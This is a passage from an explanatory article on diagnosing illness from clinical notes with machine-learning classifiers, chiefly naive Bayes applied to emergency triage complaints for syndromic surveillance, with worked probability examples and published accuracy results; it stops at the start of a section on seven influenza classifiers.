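# Machine-learning diagnosis from clinical notes: how it works, where it errs, and what it means for patients' privacy

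## What is a clinical note, and what does it mean to diagnose from one?

A clinical note is the written part of a patient's record, where doctors, nurses and other clinicians record what the patient told them, what they found and what they plan to do. The rest of the record consists of codes, measurements and tick-boxes. Roberts (2017), in *Language, Structure, and Reuse in the Electronic Health Record*, estimates that free text holds up to 70 percent of the information in an electronic record. Diagnosis from clinical notes by machine learning means giving that text to a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to assign cases to categories, and using it to infer which illness the patient has. Computer analysis of medical text is nearly as old as the computerised record, and Roberts dates one early project, on radiology reports, to 1976. Work with trained classifiers grew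 quickly from about 2000.

The following note is invented:

> Three days of fever and cough. Denies chest pain. Mother treated for tuberculosis. Review of systems otherwise negative. Teaches at the village school; husband is the fire chief.

The review of systems is a set of questions about parts of the body the patient has not mentioned. Each sentence of the note poses a different problem for a classifier.

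### Who writes what, and when

A hospital visit produces several texts, and the shortest usually comes first. In an emergency department, the triage nurse, who decides how urgently each patient needs care, types in the chief complaint, which is the patient's stated reason for coming. Sniegoski (2004), in *Automated Syndromic Classification of Chief Complaint Records*, found that complaints from several hospitals averaged between two and four words. One reads "Back pain/sob", where "sob" stands for shortness of breath. Jernite, Halpern and colleagues, in *Predicting Chief Complaints at Triage Time in the Emergency Department*, describe a triage station where the nurse also writes a short summary of the patient's history and symptoms.

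At the University Hospital of Zurich, staff write a brief admission text before treatment and an emergency department report on the whole emergency stay once it ends (Mehra, 2024, *Additional Value From Free-Text Diagnoses in Electronic Health Records*). The report usually contains a conclusion, while the admission text contains only a suspicion, so a classifier that does well on the report may have had a much easier task than one working from the admission text.

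The US federal rule on medical records, eCFR's *Condition of participation* (2021), requires a history and physical examination on file within 24 hours of a patient's admission to hospital. Ward doctors and nurses then write progress notes, which record how the patient has fared since the last entry. ASTP/ONC, the US government's health technology office, defines a radiology report as a consulting specialist's interpretation of images. The radiologist writes it for the doctor who ordered the scan, often without having met the patient.

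A doctor writes the discharge summary to describe the whole hospital stay, its outcome and the plans for follow-up. The US federal rule gives hospitals 30 days after discharge to complete the record with a final diagnosis, while Banner Health, a US hospital group, asks for the summary within seven days. The summary is probably the easiest note to diagnose from, but it arrives too late to help with the stay it covers.

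### Who reads it

Notes began as a doctor's own record and a message to colleagues. *Clinical Documentation in the 21st Century* (Kuhn, Basch and colleagues, 2015), a position paper for the American College of Physicians, traces how they gained other readers. Courts trust a record made at the time over later memory, which gives doctors a reason to write down pertinent negatives, meaning findings whose absence bears on the diagnosis. Payers later became readers too. US guidelines of 1995 and 1997 tied the fee for a consultation to what the doctor had documented, and doctors added phrases such as "ten point review of systems was negative" to satisfy them. Kuhn and colleagues call such phrases clinically meaningless. Record software now inserts many of them from templates.

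Patients are the newest readers of clinical notes. US providers are not allowed to withhold notes from them unless a specific exception applies, as OpenNotes' *ONC Federal Rule* explains. In 2024, 95% of US hospitals let patients view their notes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals made EHR engagement gains but key gaps remain*. In the national survey behind ASTP/ONC's *Individuals Access and Use Patient Portals and Smartphone Health Apps 2024*, 65% of respondents had opened their online record in the past year, though not all of them read the notes. Clinicians seem to write differently as a result of patients' access. *Changes in Documentation After Implementing Open Notes in Mental Health Care*, a 2025 study, found signs that notes became easier to follow and more empathetic once patients could read them.

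This causes problems for a program that relies on the wording of notes. A phrase may describe the condition of the patient's lungs, or it may be there to satisfy an auditor. The wording may also have changed if the classifier was trained on notes from ten years ago.

### Why clinicians prefer prose, and why software struggles with it

Hospitals have tried to replace free text for about a century. Kuhn and colleagues recount that when leading hospitals introduced forms in the early 1900s, doctors missed having room to speculate and express uncertainty, and began writing in the margins and on the backs of the sheets.

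Their successors behave much the same way. McErlean, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical evaluation of MiADE*, observed seven clinicians in London outpatient clinics, all of whom preferred to write free text. Yet over 85% of the clinicians they surveyed rated coded recording of problems, medications and allergies as important. Respondents liked prose because it let them add detail and describe how a condition affected the patient, and some liked that nobody else could alter it afterwards. In *Exploring Physicians’ Dual Perspectives on the Transition From Free Text* (Golburean, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025), surgeons and trainees at a Norwegian university hospital said they preferred free text because it was fast and flexible. They also distrusted the coded lists because they knew colleagues often left them empty. "The patient looks healthy on paper," one of them said, when the older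 notes held many illnesses. Doctors who do not rely on a list have little reason to keep it up to date, which adds to the distrust.

Some evidence suggests that free text carries information that drop-down menus miss. Mehra analysed 52,222 emergency visits for which staff had both typed a short text and picked a complaint from a menu. Of 12 symptom groups identified by keywords in the text, 8 still helped predict hospitalisation after the analysis accounted for the menu choice. Part of the text's advantage may come from the menu allowing only one complaint per patient, while the text could mention several. The keyword method also found no symptom group in about a fifth of the texts.

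Prose is useful to clinicians because it can record details that codes leave out, but those details also make it hard for software to process. A code places a patient in a group, as Roberts points out, and can't express "a few months ago" or "more or less resolved". Software that reads prose has to interpret these vague dates and hedges, along with ambiguity, specialist vocabulary and abbreviations. In one day's complaints, Sniegoski found at least one abbreviation in nearly half the records. Of the 770 abbreviations in the program's dictionary, 167 had more than one possible meaning and had to be interpreted from context. Abdominal pain appeared as "abd pn", "STOMACH HURTS" and "tummy Hurt".

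Word order matters too. Jernite and colleagues first trained their program on a bag of words, which records the words in a text and how often each occurs, but not their order. When a nurse wrote that a patient was vomiting blood but had no black or bloody stools, the program still listed blood in the stool among the five most likely complaints.

### Four tasks that share a name

Researchers use "diagnosis from text" for at least four different tasks. For the feverish teacher in the invented note, a health department watching for outbreaks only needs to add one to the day's count of respiratory illness. A researcher assembling cases of pneumonia needs to know whether this particular patient has it. The doctor in the room needs a useful suggestion immediately, while the billing office needs the right code but can wait until the doctors have decided on a diagnosis.

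Outbreak detection works on the largest scale. By 2026 the CDC, the US public health agency, was receiving data from at least 86% of the country's emergency departments, often within 24 hours of the visit, according to its *About NSSP*. Programs sort patients' complaints into broad syndromes. Sniegoski's program used eight: death, gastrointestinal, neurological, rash, respiratory, sepsis, unspecified infection and other. Broad categories can be set up quickly, and during the SARS outbreak the developers assembled a new one from existing symptom groups in less than a day. Individual mistakes do limited harm if the error rate stays steady, because analysts are looking for a jump in the count. The programs' general accuracy is harder to establish. A 2026 review, *Advocating the potential of artificial intelligence for syndrome discovery*, found that the most common approach sorts English complaints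 into respiratory syndromes using private data and unpublished code, so outsiders can check little of the work.

Errors matter more when the goal is to find cases of one disease. The Syndromic Surveillance Knowledge Repository (2025) includes a query for congenital syphilis, an infection passed from mother to child, that searches complaint text and discharge codes together. Its developers warn that a visit the query finds may not be a true case and may need further investigation. Using an imperfect search this way is reasonable if someone investigates the visits it finds.

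Coding for billing happens after the patient has received care. Professional coders, or programs that imitate them, translate the record into codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), whose current US version allows codes of up to seven characters. The diagnosis is often already written in the record, and the hard part is choosing among thousands of similar codes. A program can therefore be excellent at coding without being able to diagnose patients.

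Machine diagnosis can mean advice during care, but the term also covers more modest tools. MiADE, which McErlean and colleagues tested, scans a note as the clinician saves it and suggests codes for the diagnoses the clinician has already written. Clinicians accepted 22% of its suggestions at first, and 77% after the developers restricted it to diagnoses under a relevant heading. The number of diagnoses recorded per outpatient visit rose by an estimated 23.7% after MiADE was introduced, but the tool probably caused little of that increase, since clinicians who never used it recorded an almost identical gain. Diagnoses per visit went from 0.81 to 1.03 among the 14 clinicians who used it, and from 0.59 to 0.81 among the 26 who had access but never used it. Proposing an illness that nobody has yet named is much harder. Researchers have tried this too, and Jernite and colleagues mention earlier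 programs that used chief complaints to help diagnose pneumonia and predict heart attacks.

### How to tell whether a classifier works

Each of these tasks needs a reference standard, the source that developers treat as the true answer. For tuberculosis, it might be a laboratory culture. When nobody has time to check thousands of records, it is often the billing code, which McErlean and colleagues used to judge whether hospital problem lists were complete. Codes are easy to obtain but can contain many errors. Golburean and colleagues cite a study of 14 Norwegian hospitals in which the main diagnosis code was incorrect for 37.8% of stays in 2003 and 36.2% in 2008. Those figures are old and come from one country, but a classifier that matched such codes perfectly would also reproduce their errors.

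Sniegoski checked the surveillance program against a person's reading of the same complaints. A good score therefore shows that the program and the reader agreed about the words, but not whether the patient had the illness.

Developers then divide their labelled notes into a training set, from which the classifier learns, and a test set, which they keep back to measure how well it does on new notes. Jernite and colleagues split 97,000 triage notes into 58,000 for training, 19,500 for testing, and a validation set of 19,500 for adjusting the program before the test.

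Suppose a test set contains 1,000 notes, and 100 of the patients have pneumonia. The classifier flags 80 of those 100, along with 90 of the 900 patients without pneumonia.

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the classifier flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag: 810 of 900, or 90%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease: 80 of 170, or 47%.

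Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. If only 10 patients in 1,000 had pneumonia, the same classifier would flag 8 of them along with 99 others, and its positive predictive value would fall to about 7%.

Most classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a patient is flagged. A lower cut-off flags more sick patients but also more healthy ones. The AUC (area under the curve) measures performance without a chosen cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the patient with pneumonia scored higher in nine out of ten such pairs, the AUC would be 0.9. For a classifier of chief complaints at the University of Pittsburgh, Sniegoski gives values from 0.80 to 0.97, depending on the syndrome. Even a classifier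 with an AUC of 0.97 can have a poor positive predictive value when the disease is rare, because the AUC doesn't depend on how many healthy patients there are for each sick one.

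## How does naive Bayes turn the words of a note into a diagnosis?

Naive Bayes treats each word in a note as a separate piece of evidence for or against a diagnosis, and combines the evidence by multiplying probabilities. It is called "naive" because it assumes that, given the diagnosis, the words are independent of one another, which is rarely true of language. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, trace the method to 1961, when a researcher at the RAND Corporation used it to sort journal abstracts by subject. Spam filters began using it in the 1990s, and some researchers still apply it to patients' records. A 2025 study, *AI language model applications for early diagnosis of childhood epilepsy*, applied it to letters from children's first consultations.

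### Cleaning the text and counting the words

Training begins with notes that already have a diagnosis. Software first standardizes the text so that different spellings of a word count as the same word. *An automated, broad-based, near real-time public health surveillance system* (Muscatello, Churches and colleagues, 2005) describes a program that monitored text typed by triage nurses for signs of outbreaks in Sydney around the 2003 Rugby World Cup. The program converted the text to lower case, corrected the spelling against a medical vocabulary, expanded abbreviations and joined some common phrases into single terms. It also replaced measurements with words, so a high temperature became "fever". Finally, it removed very common words such as "and" and "the", although Jurafsky and Martin report that this step usually doesn't improve results.

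Training also requires a diagnosis for each visit. Labelling enough visits by hand would have been a very large task, so the Sydney team used the provisional diagnosis codes that emergency staff had entered. They trained a separate classifier for each syndrome, so one visit could receive several labels.

To recognise influenza, the program then counts what share of the training notes belong to influenza patients (the prior probability) and how common each word is in influenza notes and in all the others. This takes only one pass over the notes, according to a textbook page from the Stanford NLP Group. That is a large part of the method's appeal, because retraining takes little computation. The Sydney system was initially retrained every week to keep up with changes in how nurses wrote.

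### From counts to a probability

The expression P(A | B) means the probability of A given B. Counting words gives P(fever | influenza), the probability that an influenza patient's note contains "fever". A doctor wants to know the reverse, the probability of influenza given the note. Bayes' rule connects the two:

> P(influenza | note) = P(note | influenza) × P(influenza) ÷ P(note)

The last term, P(note), is the same for every diagnosis, so a program that only has to pick the most likely diagnosis can ignore it.

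P(note | influenza) is the difficult part, because the training notes probably don't include another note exactly like this one. Even if a program records only whether each of 500 words is present, there are 2⁵⁰⁰ possible notes, far more than any hospital could collect. Naive Bayes gets around this with its independence assumption:

> P(word 1, word 2, … | influenza) = P(word 1 | influenza) × P(word 2 | influenza) × …

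Now the program needs only 500 probabilities for each diagnosis. The assumption still allows fever and cough to occur together across the whole hospital, since influenza causes both. But it allows no further connection, so among influenza patients, those with a fever must be no more likely to have a cough than those without one.

When there are only two possibilities, influenza or something else, the arithmetic is easier with odds. A 10% probability is the same as odds of 1 to 9, meaning one patient with influenza for every nine without. Each word then has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the word is in patients with the disease than in patients without it:

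> odds after reading the note = prior odds × ratio for word 1 × ratio for word 2 × …

If 10% of patients at this clinic have influenza, the odds that the feverish teacher from the invented note has it start at 1 to 9. "Fever" occurs in 80% of influenza notes and 20% of other notes, so its ratio is 4. "Cough" occurs in 75% of influenza notes and 25% of other notes, so its ratio is 3. Multiplying the starting odds by both ratios gives 1/9 × 4 × 3, or 12 to 9, which is a probability of 57%.

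Counting patients gives the same result. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have influenza and 900 don't. If the words "fever" and "cough" are independent within each group, both appear in the notes of 60 of the 100 patients with influenza (80% of 75%) and 45 of the 900 without it (20% of 25%). So 60 of the 105 patients whose notes mention both words have influenza, or 57%.

In practice, programs add the logarithms of the ratios instead of multiplying the ratios, because the product of hundreds of small probabilities can be too small for a computer to store. The natural logarithm of the teacher's prior odds is −2.20. "Fever" adds 1.39 and "cough" adds 1.10, which gives 0.29, the logarithm of 12/9. Each word therefore has a fixed weight, positive if it favours influenza and negative if it counts against it. Anyone can print the list of weights and read it.

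This example used only two words. A real classifier would also have weights for "chest", "pain", "tuberculosis" and "school", and because a bag of words ignores word order, "denies chest pain" would count almost the same as a complaint of chest pain. The example's ratios also make diagnosis look easier than it is. In Sydney, the classifier found only 22% of the visits that staff had coded as influenza, compared with 94% of those coded as abdominal pain. Muscatello and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect a specific diagnosis from what a nurse knows at triage. The nurse's text usually already contains "abdominal pain", whereas influenza looks like many other infections.

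### Whether a word appears, or how often

The two common versions of naive Bayes define P(word | influenza) differently. For "fever", the Bernoulli version uses the share of influenza notes that contain the word at least once, as the teacher's example did. The multinomial version combines all the influenza notes into one long text and uses the share of its words that are "fever". If "fever" occurs three times in a new note, the multinomial version multiplies by the word's ratio three times, while the Bernoulli version multiplies by it once.

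The Bernoulli version also counts the words missing from a note, a step the teacher's example left out. Suppose "aches" occurs in 50% of influenza notes and 10% of others. The teacher's note doesn't mention aches. Since 50% of influenza notes and 90% of others omit the word, the odds of influenza are multiplied by 0.5/0.9, and its probability falls from 57% to 43%. Lowering the probability is reasonable if the clinician would have recorded aches, but not if the note is a four-word triage complaint.

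McCallum and Nigam, in *A Comparison of Event Models for Naive Bayes Text Classification*, tested both versions on five collections of web pages, newsgroup posts and news articles. The multinomial version made 27% fewer errors on average. The Bernoulli version performed best with a small vocabulary and poorly with a large one. When sorting web pages about science into 95 categories, the multinomial version reached 54% accuracy and the Bernoulli version 41%. On university web pages the two were almost equal, at 86% and 87%.

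None of these collections was medical, so the 27% may not carry over to clinical notes, though some of the reasons for it probably do. McCallum and Nigam point out that a long document is more likely to contain any given word, whatever its topic, and the Bernoulli version doesn't adjust for this. Discharge summaries vary greatly in length, so they probably have this problem. Triage complaints are short and seldom repeat a word, so for them the two versions differ mainly in how they treat missing words.

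The Bernoulli version makes it easier to add facts that are not words, such as whether the patient arrived by ambulance. It can treat such a fact exactly like a word, whereas the multinomial version needs a separate calculation. A compromise, which Jurafsky and Martin call binary naive Bayes, works like the multinomial version but counts each word at most once per document. For many tasks it does better than full counts, and it limits the distortion when record software repeats a phrase within a note.

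### Words the classifier has not met before

Suppose no influenza note in the training set contains the word "village". The program then estimates P(village | influenza) as zero. Because the method multiplies the word probabilities together, that one zero makes the probability of influenza zero for any note containing the word. The classifier would rule out influenza even if the teacher's note recorded a fever, a cough and a positive influenza test.

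The usual remedy is add-one smoothing, also known as Laplace smoothing. The program pretends that it has seen every word in its vocabulary one more time than it really has. In the multinomial version this gives:

> P(word | influenza) = (count of the word in influenza text + 1) ÷ (total words in influenza text + vocabulary size)

The Bernoulli version is similar but counts notes instead of words. It adds one to the number of influenza notes that contain the word and two to the total number of influenza notes.

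When one diagnosis has much less text than the other, as is normal for an uncommon disease, smoothing makes unseen words count as evidence for the diagnosis with less text. With 1,000 words of influenza text, 9,000 words of other text and a vocabulary of 500, a word that occurs in neither gets a probability of 1/1,500 under influenza and 1/9,500 under everything else. Both probabilities are tiny, but only their ratio affects the result, and it favours influenza by about 6 to 1. *Improved Naive Bayes for Extremely Skewed Misclassification Costs* makes the same general point, that the odds can be high even when the probabilities behind them are very low. One such word in the teacher's note would raise the probability of influenza from 57% to 89%, and two would raise it to 98%.

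Jurafsky and Martin recommend ignoring any word that never occurred in training, which solves the problem for those words but not for rare ones. In the same example, a word that occurred once in the other text and never in influenza text gets a probability of 1/1,500 for influenza and 2/9,500 for the other text, which still favours influenza by about 3 to 1. The word would have to occur six times in the other text before it counted against influenza. Adding a number smaller than one reduces this effect. If the program adds 0.1, a word seen only once, in the other text, already counts slightly against influenza.

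### Why the probabilities are too extreme

The independence assumption causes a different kind of error, because clinicians often describe the same thing more than once. Suppose the teacher's note said "fever" and also "febrile", which means having a fever. If "febrile" also has a ratio of 4, the classifier multiplies by 4 twice. The odds rise from 12:9 to 48:9, and the probability from 57% to 84%, although the second word adds no information about the patient.

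Longer notes give more opportunities for this. Bennett, in *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes' Posterior Estimates*, found evidence that the probabilities approach zero or one exponentially as documents get longer. Each new word multiplies the odds, whether or not it adds information. In an example from the Stanford NLP Group, the true probabilities of two categories are 60% and 40%, but naive Bayes estimates them at 99% and 1%.

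The classifier still picks the right category in that example, because 99% and 60% are both more than half. This is the standard explanation for why such a crude method classifies well. Double counting also often leaves the ranking of patients by their likelihood of disease unchanged. If it exaggerates everyone's score to a similar degree, the patients stay in the same order. The AUC depends only on that order, so a classifier can have an excellent AUC even when its probabilities are badly wrong.

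The classifier can still rank patients in the wrong order, though. For example, one patient's note might say "fever" and "febrile", and another's might say "fever" and "cough". The classifier gives the first patient odds of 16 to 9 and the second odds of 12 to 9, so it ranks the first higher. But "fever" and "febrile" are the same finding, so the first patient's odds should be 4 to 9. Errors like this are most likely when some notes are much longer or more repetitive than others.

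A doctor therefore shouldn't read a naive Bayes score of 99% as a 99% chance of disease. Developers usually choose a cut-off score by trying several on real data. The Sydney team chose the cut-off that made the classifier's daily counts most closely track those from diagnosis codes, a criterion that suits outbreak detection.

### Adapting to an epidemic

Naive Bayes keeps the prior probability separate from the word probabilities, so a user can change either one alone. If influenza spreads until 30% of the clinic's patients have it, the prior odds become 3 to 7. The teacher's "fever" and "cough" still multiply the odds by 12, which makes them 36 to 7, a probability of 84%. In summer, when perhaps 1% of patients have influenza, the same two words raise the probability to only 11%.

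Changing the prior adds the same amount to every patient's log-odds. It therefore doesn't change the ranking or the AUC, but it does change how many patients score above a fixed cut-off. During an epidemic the prior is higher, so the classifier will rightly flag more patients.

The right prior may be very different from the share of cases in the training set. *A Bayesian System to Detect and Track Outbreaks of Influenza-Like Illnesses*, published in 2024, used training data from five Pittsburgh-area hospitals, with 815 laboratory-confirmed influenza visits and 59,428 visits for something other than the four viruses under study. Influenza made up a little over 1% of these visits. That share depends on which patients had a laboratory test and how the researchers chose the comparison visits, so a doctor can't use it to judge how common influenza is this week. Regular retraining only partly solves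 the problem. The Sydney system retrained on all its past visits, so its prior would have changed slowly in a sudden epidemic.

Recent laboratory results are a better source for the prior. Using the classifier's own count of cases would be circular, since false alarms would raise the prior and the higher prior would produce more false alarms. Changing the prior does not correct for changes in the notes themselves. During a well-publicised epidemic, people with milder symptoms may come to hospital, and nurses may write "flu" where they used to write "fever". The word probabilities would then be out of date as well.

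### A test on 28,990 triage entries

*Bayesian Classification of Triage Diagnoses for the Early Detection of Epidemics* (Olszewski, 2003) tested naive Bayes on one month of triage entries from an emergency department in Utah, with the aim of spotting outbreaks early. A triage nurse's entry is available as soon as the patient arrives. Final diagnoses would have been the most direct source, but an earlier study had found that they became available 7.5 hours after admission on average, and in one case more than three days after.

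A physician read all 28,990 entries, each between one and ten words long, and assigned each to one or more of eight syndromes. "Constitutional" covered general symptoms such as fever and chills, and "botulinic" covered eye problems and difficulty speaking or swallowing, which can be signs of botulism. "Other" covered everything that outbreak surveillance does not track, such as injuries.

Olszewski used ten-fold cross-validation. He divided the entries at random into ten parts, trained the classifier on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set once. Every entry was therefore used for both training and testing, but never in the same round. He also compared a classifier that used single words with one that used pairs of neighbouring words, which keep some of the word order. The table gives the average AUC over the ten rounds.

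| Syndrome | Entries | AUC, single words | AUC, word pairs | AUC, single words after spelling and wording fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 17,166 | 0.957 | 0.896 | 0.964 |
| Gastrointestinal | 4,082 | 0.945 | 0.891 | 0.954 |
| Respiratory | 3,438 | 0.957 | 0.888 | 0.968 |
| Neurological | 2,521 | 0.924 | 0.830 | 0.935 |
| Constitutional | 1,848 | 0.931 | 0.853 | 0.941 |
| Hemorrhagic (bleeding) | 799 | 0.926 | 0.866 | 0.934 |
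| Rash | 317 | 0.910 | 0.837 | 0.922 |
| Botulinic | 85 | 0.781 | 0.702 | 0.798 |

The classifier that used single words outperformed the one that used word pairs for every syndrome. A pair such as "chest pain" carries more information than its two words do separately, but pairs recur much less often than single words, so many pairs in the test entries had never occurred in training. Olszewski suggests that a larger training set might have improved the word-pair results. A third classifier, which gave pairs 95% of the weight and single words 5%, came close to the single-word results, probably because it could rely on single words when a pair was missing from the training data.

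The weakest result was for the botulinic syndrome, which had only 85 entries. Each round used about 76 of them for training and the other eight or nine for testing. The AUC also varied far more between rounds than it did for the common syndromes. More examples would probably have helped, as Olszewski says, but outbreak surveillance exists partly to catch diseases too rare to provide many.

Olszewski found that errors came mainly from misspellings such as "cugh fever", unusual terms such as "naus" for nausea, and compound complaints such as "fever cough vomiting". The classifier had no smoothing, so a misspelled or unusual word that was absent from its training data had a probability of zero, which cancelled the evidence from the rest of the entry. If it had ignored "cugh", it could still have used "fever". Compound complaints belong to several syndromes at once. "Vomiting" is rare in respiratory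 entries and "cough" is rare in gastrointestinal ones, so each word lowered the score of the syndrome that the other supported.

A list of corrections for spelling and terminology raised every AUC, but only slightly. The corrected results match the range that Sniegoski gives for the Pittsburgh classifier. The list was specific to these entries, so an automatic spell checker might have helped less.

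At one cut-off, the single-word classifier found 91% of respiratory entries with a specificity of 97%. An earlier study using billing-style codes found only 44% of respiratory illness at the same specificity. Olszewski concludes that triage text is the better source, which may well be right, but the two figures come from different studies. The physician who labelled the Utah entries also judged them only by their words, so the 91%, like Sniegoski's results, measures agreement with a reader.

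Dara, Dowling and colleagues (2008) returned to the problem of compound complaints in *Evaluation of preprocessing techniques for chief complaint classification*. They trained a naive Bayes classifier on 28,990 entries from Utah and tested it on 10,161 other complaints. The classifier chose only the most likely syndrome for each complaint, so it would miss part of one like "cough/nausea". When software split such complaints into their parts first, sensitivity rose for all seven syndromes they measured, and for constitutional symptoms it rose from 50% to 84%. The classifier found 312 constitutional complaints that it had previously missed, but it also wrongly flagged 214 others that it had previously got right.

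Correcting spelling and replacing synonyms barely improved the classifier's results, even though one cleaning program altered 55% of the complaints and most of its changes were correct. A few changes were harmful. The program turned "A FIB ANXIETY", where "a fib" is a heart rhythm disorder, into "a fibula anxiety", and shortened "unable to urinate" to "urinate". Dara and colleagues also tested a hand-written list of keywords, which assigned any complaint containing "diar" to the gastrointestinal syndrome. Once the complaints had been split, naive Bayes and the keyword list performed about equally well on most syndromes. For entries this short, a careful list of words may be nearly as good as a trained classifier.

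### Finding the symptoms first

Long notes contain many words that have nothing to do with the illness. One way to handle this is to use two programs. The first, a parser, searches the note for symptoms and other findings and records whether each is present. The second, the classifier, receives only that list. For the invented note, the list might read "fever: present; cough: present; chest pain: absent", and it would leave out the village school and the fire chief.

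*Applications of Machine Learning Approaches in Emergency Medicine*, a 2019 review, describes an influenza detector built this way. The researchers compared two parsers, Topaz and MedLEE, with a human expert who extracted the findings from emergency department reports by hand. They combined each of the three with three classifiers, for a total of nine experiments. The classifiers were Bayesian networks, a broader family of models that includes naive Bayes. A Bayesian network can include direct links between findings, so it doesn't have to treat fever and chills as independent.

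The design can also look for a disease that nobody has described yet. *A Bayesian approach for detecting a disease that is not being modeled*, a 2020 study, covered patients with a fever and either a cough or a sore throat who had tested negative for a set of common viruses. Software turned each patient's emergency report into a list of yes-or-no symptoms. A second program compared how common the symptoms were in a normal period and a later one, then calculated the odds that a new disease had appeared.

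Systems still commonly work in two steps, first extracting information from a note and then classifying it. The survey *Recent Progress in the Application of Natural Language Processing*, from November 2026, found few recent studies of infections other than COVID-19, but those typically identified medical concepts in a report before classifying it. The 2026 review *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care* covered 226 studies, of which 77% extracted information from notes and 27% classified diagnoses. Some did both, using the output of one step in the next.

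Extraction reduces several of the problems described above. "Fever" and "febrile" become a single finding, so the classifier doesn't count them twice, and a few dozen findings need far less training data than thousands of words. But the classifier can't recover anything the parser misses or misreads. *A study of the transferability of influenza case detection systems* concluded that a more accurate parser could further improve the detection of influenza. Someone also has to choose the list of findings in advance, and any useful clue that isn't on it will be lost.

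## How accurate have trained classifiers been, and do they work in another hospital?

Published accuracy figures for these classifiers vary widely, and much of the variation comes from the reference standard. Olszewski compared the classifier's output with the judgment of a physician who read the same few words. Naive Bayes does noticeably worse when the standard is whether the patient is actually ill, which is what a doctor or health department wants to know.

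### From the words to the patient

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh used both kinds of standard to test CoCo, a naive Bayes program that sorts chief complaints into syndromes. *Three Stages of Evaluation for Syndromic Surveillance from Chief-Complaint Classification*, by Chapman, Dowling and colleagues, describes three tests, the first of which was Olszewski's. *Classification of emergency department chief complaints into 7 syndromes*, by Chapman, Dowling and Wagner (2005), reports the second. CoCo sorted the complaints of 527,228 patients who came to one Pittsburgh hospital over 13 years, and the researchers compared the syndromes it assigned with the main diagnosis codes at discharge.

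*Chief Complaints and ICD Codes*, a chapter by Wagner, Hogan and colleagues in a handbook on disease surveillance, reports a stricter comparison, in which physicians read each patient's full emergency department report and decided which syndrome the patient had.

| Syndrome | Sensitivity against discharge codes | Specificity against discharge codes | Sensitivity against physicians' review |
|---|---|---|---|
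| Hemorrhagic | 75% | 99% | 39% |
| Gastrointestinal | 69% | 95% | 22% |
| Neurological | 67% | 93% | 31% |
| Respiratory | 63% | 94% | 34% |
| Rash | 47% | 99% | 31% |
| Constitutional | 46% | 97% | 27% |
| Botulinic | 30% | 99% | 10% |

CoCo detected a smaller share of the patients with each syndrome when it was judged against physicians' chart review instead of discharge codes, although its specificity stayed at 90% or more. The two sets of results come from different patients, so the change of standard may not explain the whole drop. For the chart review, the researchers had searched for patients with diseases that matter to outbreak surveillance, and those patients may have been harder to recognise from a few words. Wagner and colleagues put the sensitivity for broad syndromes at about 60% and the specificity at about 95%, which is close to the results against discharge codes, even though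 they consider chart review the more accurate standard.

Narrower syndromes are even harder to detect. Health departments often want to count only patients who have a fever along with another symptom, such as a cough, because fever makes an infection more likely. Chapman and Dowling (2007), in *Can Chief Complaints Identify Patients with Febrile Syndromes?*, call the use of fever in syndrome definitions arbitrary and unsystematic. Complaints seldom contain enough information to apply a definition that includes fever. According to Wagner and colleagues, only 5% of 610 patients who had a syndrome with fever had a complaint that mentioned both the fever and the other symptom. CoCo combined with a keyword search for fever found between 0% and 12% of these patients, depending on the syndrome.

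CoCo did much better on the third test, outbreak detection. Its counts revealed all three respiratory and all three gastrointestinal outbreaks among children in Utah, with no false alarms. The warnings came earlier than those based on hospital discharge diagnoses, by an average of 10.3 days for the respiratory outbreaks and 29 days for the gastrointestinal ones. Six outbreaks is a very small sample, though, and the 95% confidence interval for the 29-day average runs from about 4 to 54 days.

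Even a classifier that finds most of the patients may not give a useful daily count. In Sydney, Muscatello and colleagues' classifier found 83% of the visits that staff had coded as pneumonia, but its daily counts had a correlation of only 0.38 with the coded counts. For all respiratory illness, it found only 74% of the visits, but the correlation was 0.77. Pneumonia is less common, so a few false alarms probably distort its daily count more.

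### Why most alarms are false when an illness is rare

In 2002, Ivanov and colleagues tested a naive Bayes classifier for acute gastrointestinal illness against human review of emergency department reports. Wagner and colleagues report that the classifier had a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 94%. The 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity is 35% to 85%, about what one would get from finding 10 of only 16 sick patients. Olszewski reports that diagnosis codes entered at admission had a sensitivity of 32% and a specificity of 99% in the same study.

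The share of flagged patients who are ill (the positive predictive value) depends on how common the illness is, as in the earlier pneumonia example. If 10 of 1,000 patients are ill, naive Bayes flags about 6 of them (63%). It also flags about 59 of the 990 others (6%), so its positive predictive value is about 10%. If an outbreak raises the number of ill patients to 100, naive Bayes flags 63 of them and 54 of the others, and the positive predictive value rises to 54%.

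| Patients ill per 1,000 | Method | Ill patients flagged | Others flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Naive Bayes | 6 | 59 | 10% |
| 10 | Admission codes | 3 | 10 | 24% |
| 100 | Naive Bayes | 63 | 54 | 54% |
| 100 | Admission codes | 32 | 9 | 78% |

The codes look better by this measure, but they miss two-thirds of the patients. The better method depends on what happens after an alarm. Finding twice as many patients may justify 59 false alarms if a nurse only has to make a phone call, but probably not if each alarm puts someone in an isolation room.

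Developers can partly control the balance between missed cases and false alarms by choosing how to combine text with codes. *Automated Detection Of GI Syndrome Using Structured And Non Structured Data* (2022) compared two rules. One flagged a visit if either the text or the code suggested gastrointestinal illness, and had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 84%. The other required both, and had a sensitivity of 51% and a specificity of 98%. If 10 of 1,000 patients were ill, the first rule would find all 10 and raise about 158 false alarms, while the second would find about 5 and raise about 20.

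The effect of prevalence also appears in real surveillance, although it can be small. *Issues in Building a Nursing Home Syndromic Surveillance System with Textmining* describes a program that searched French nursing-home records for influenza-like illness and gastroenteritis. At the peaks of the winter epidemics, 98% of its detections were correct for influenza-like illness and 96% for gastroenteritis. In a summer week without an epidemic, the figures were 95% and 92%. One false alarm came from a record of someone's son having flu. Another came from a record about a lock, because the French word for "unjammed", *dégrippée*, contains the stem of *grippe*, or influenza.

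### Seven classifiers for influenza

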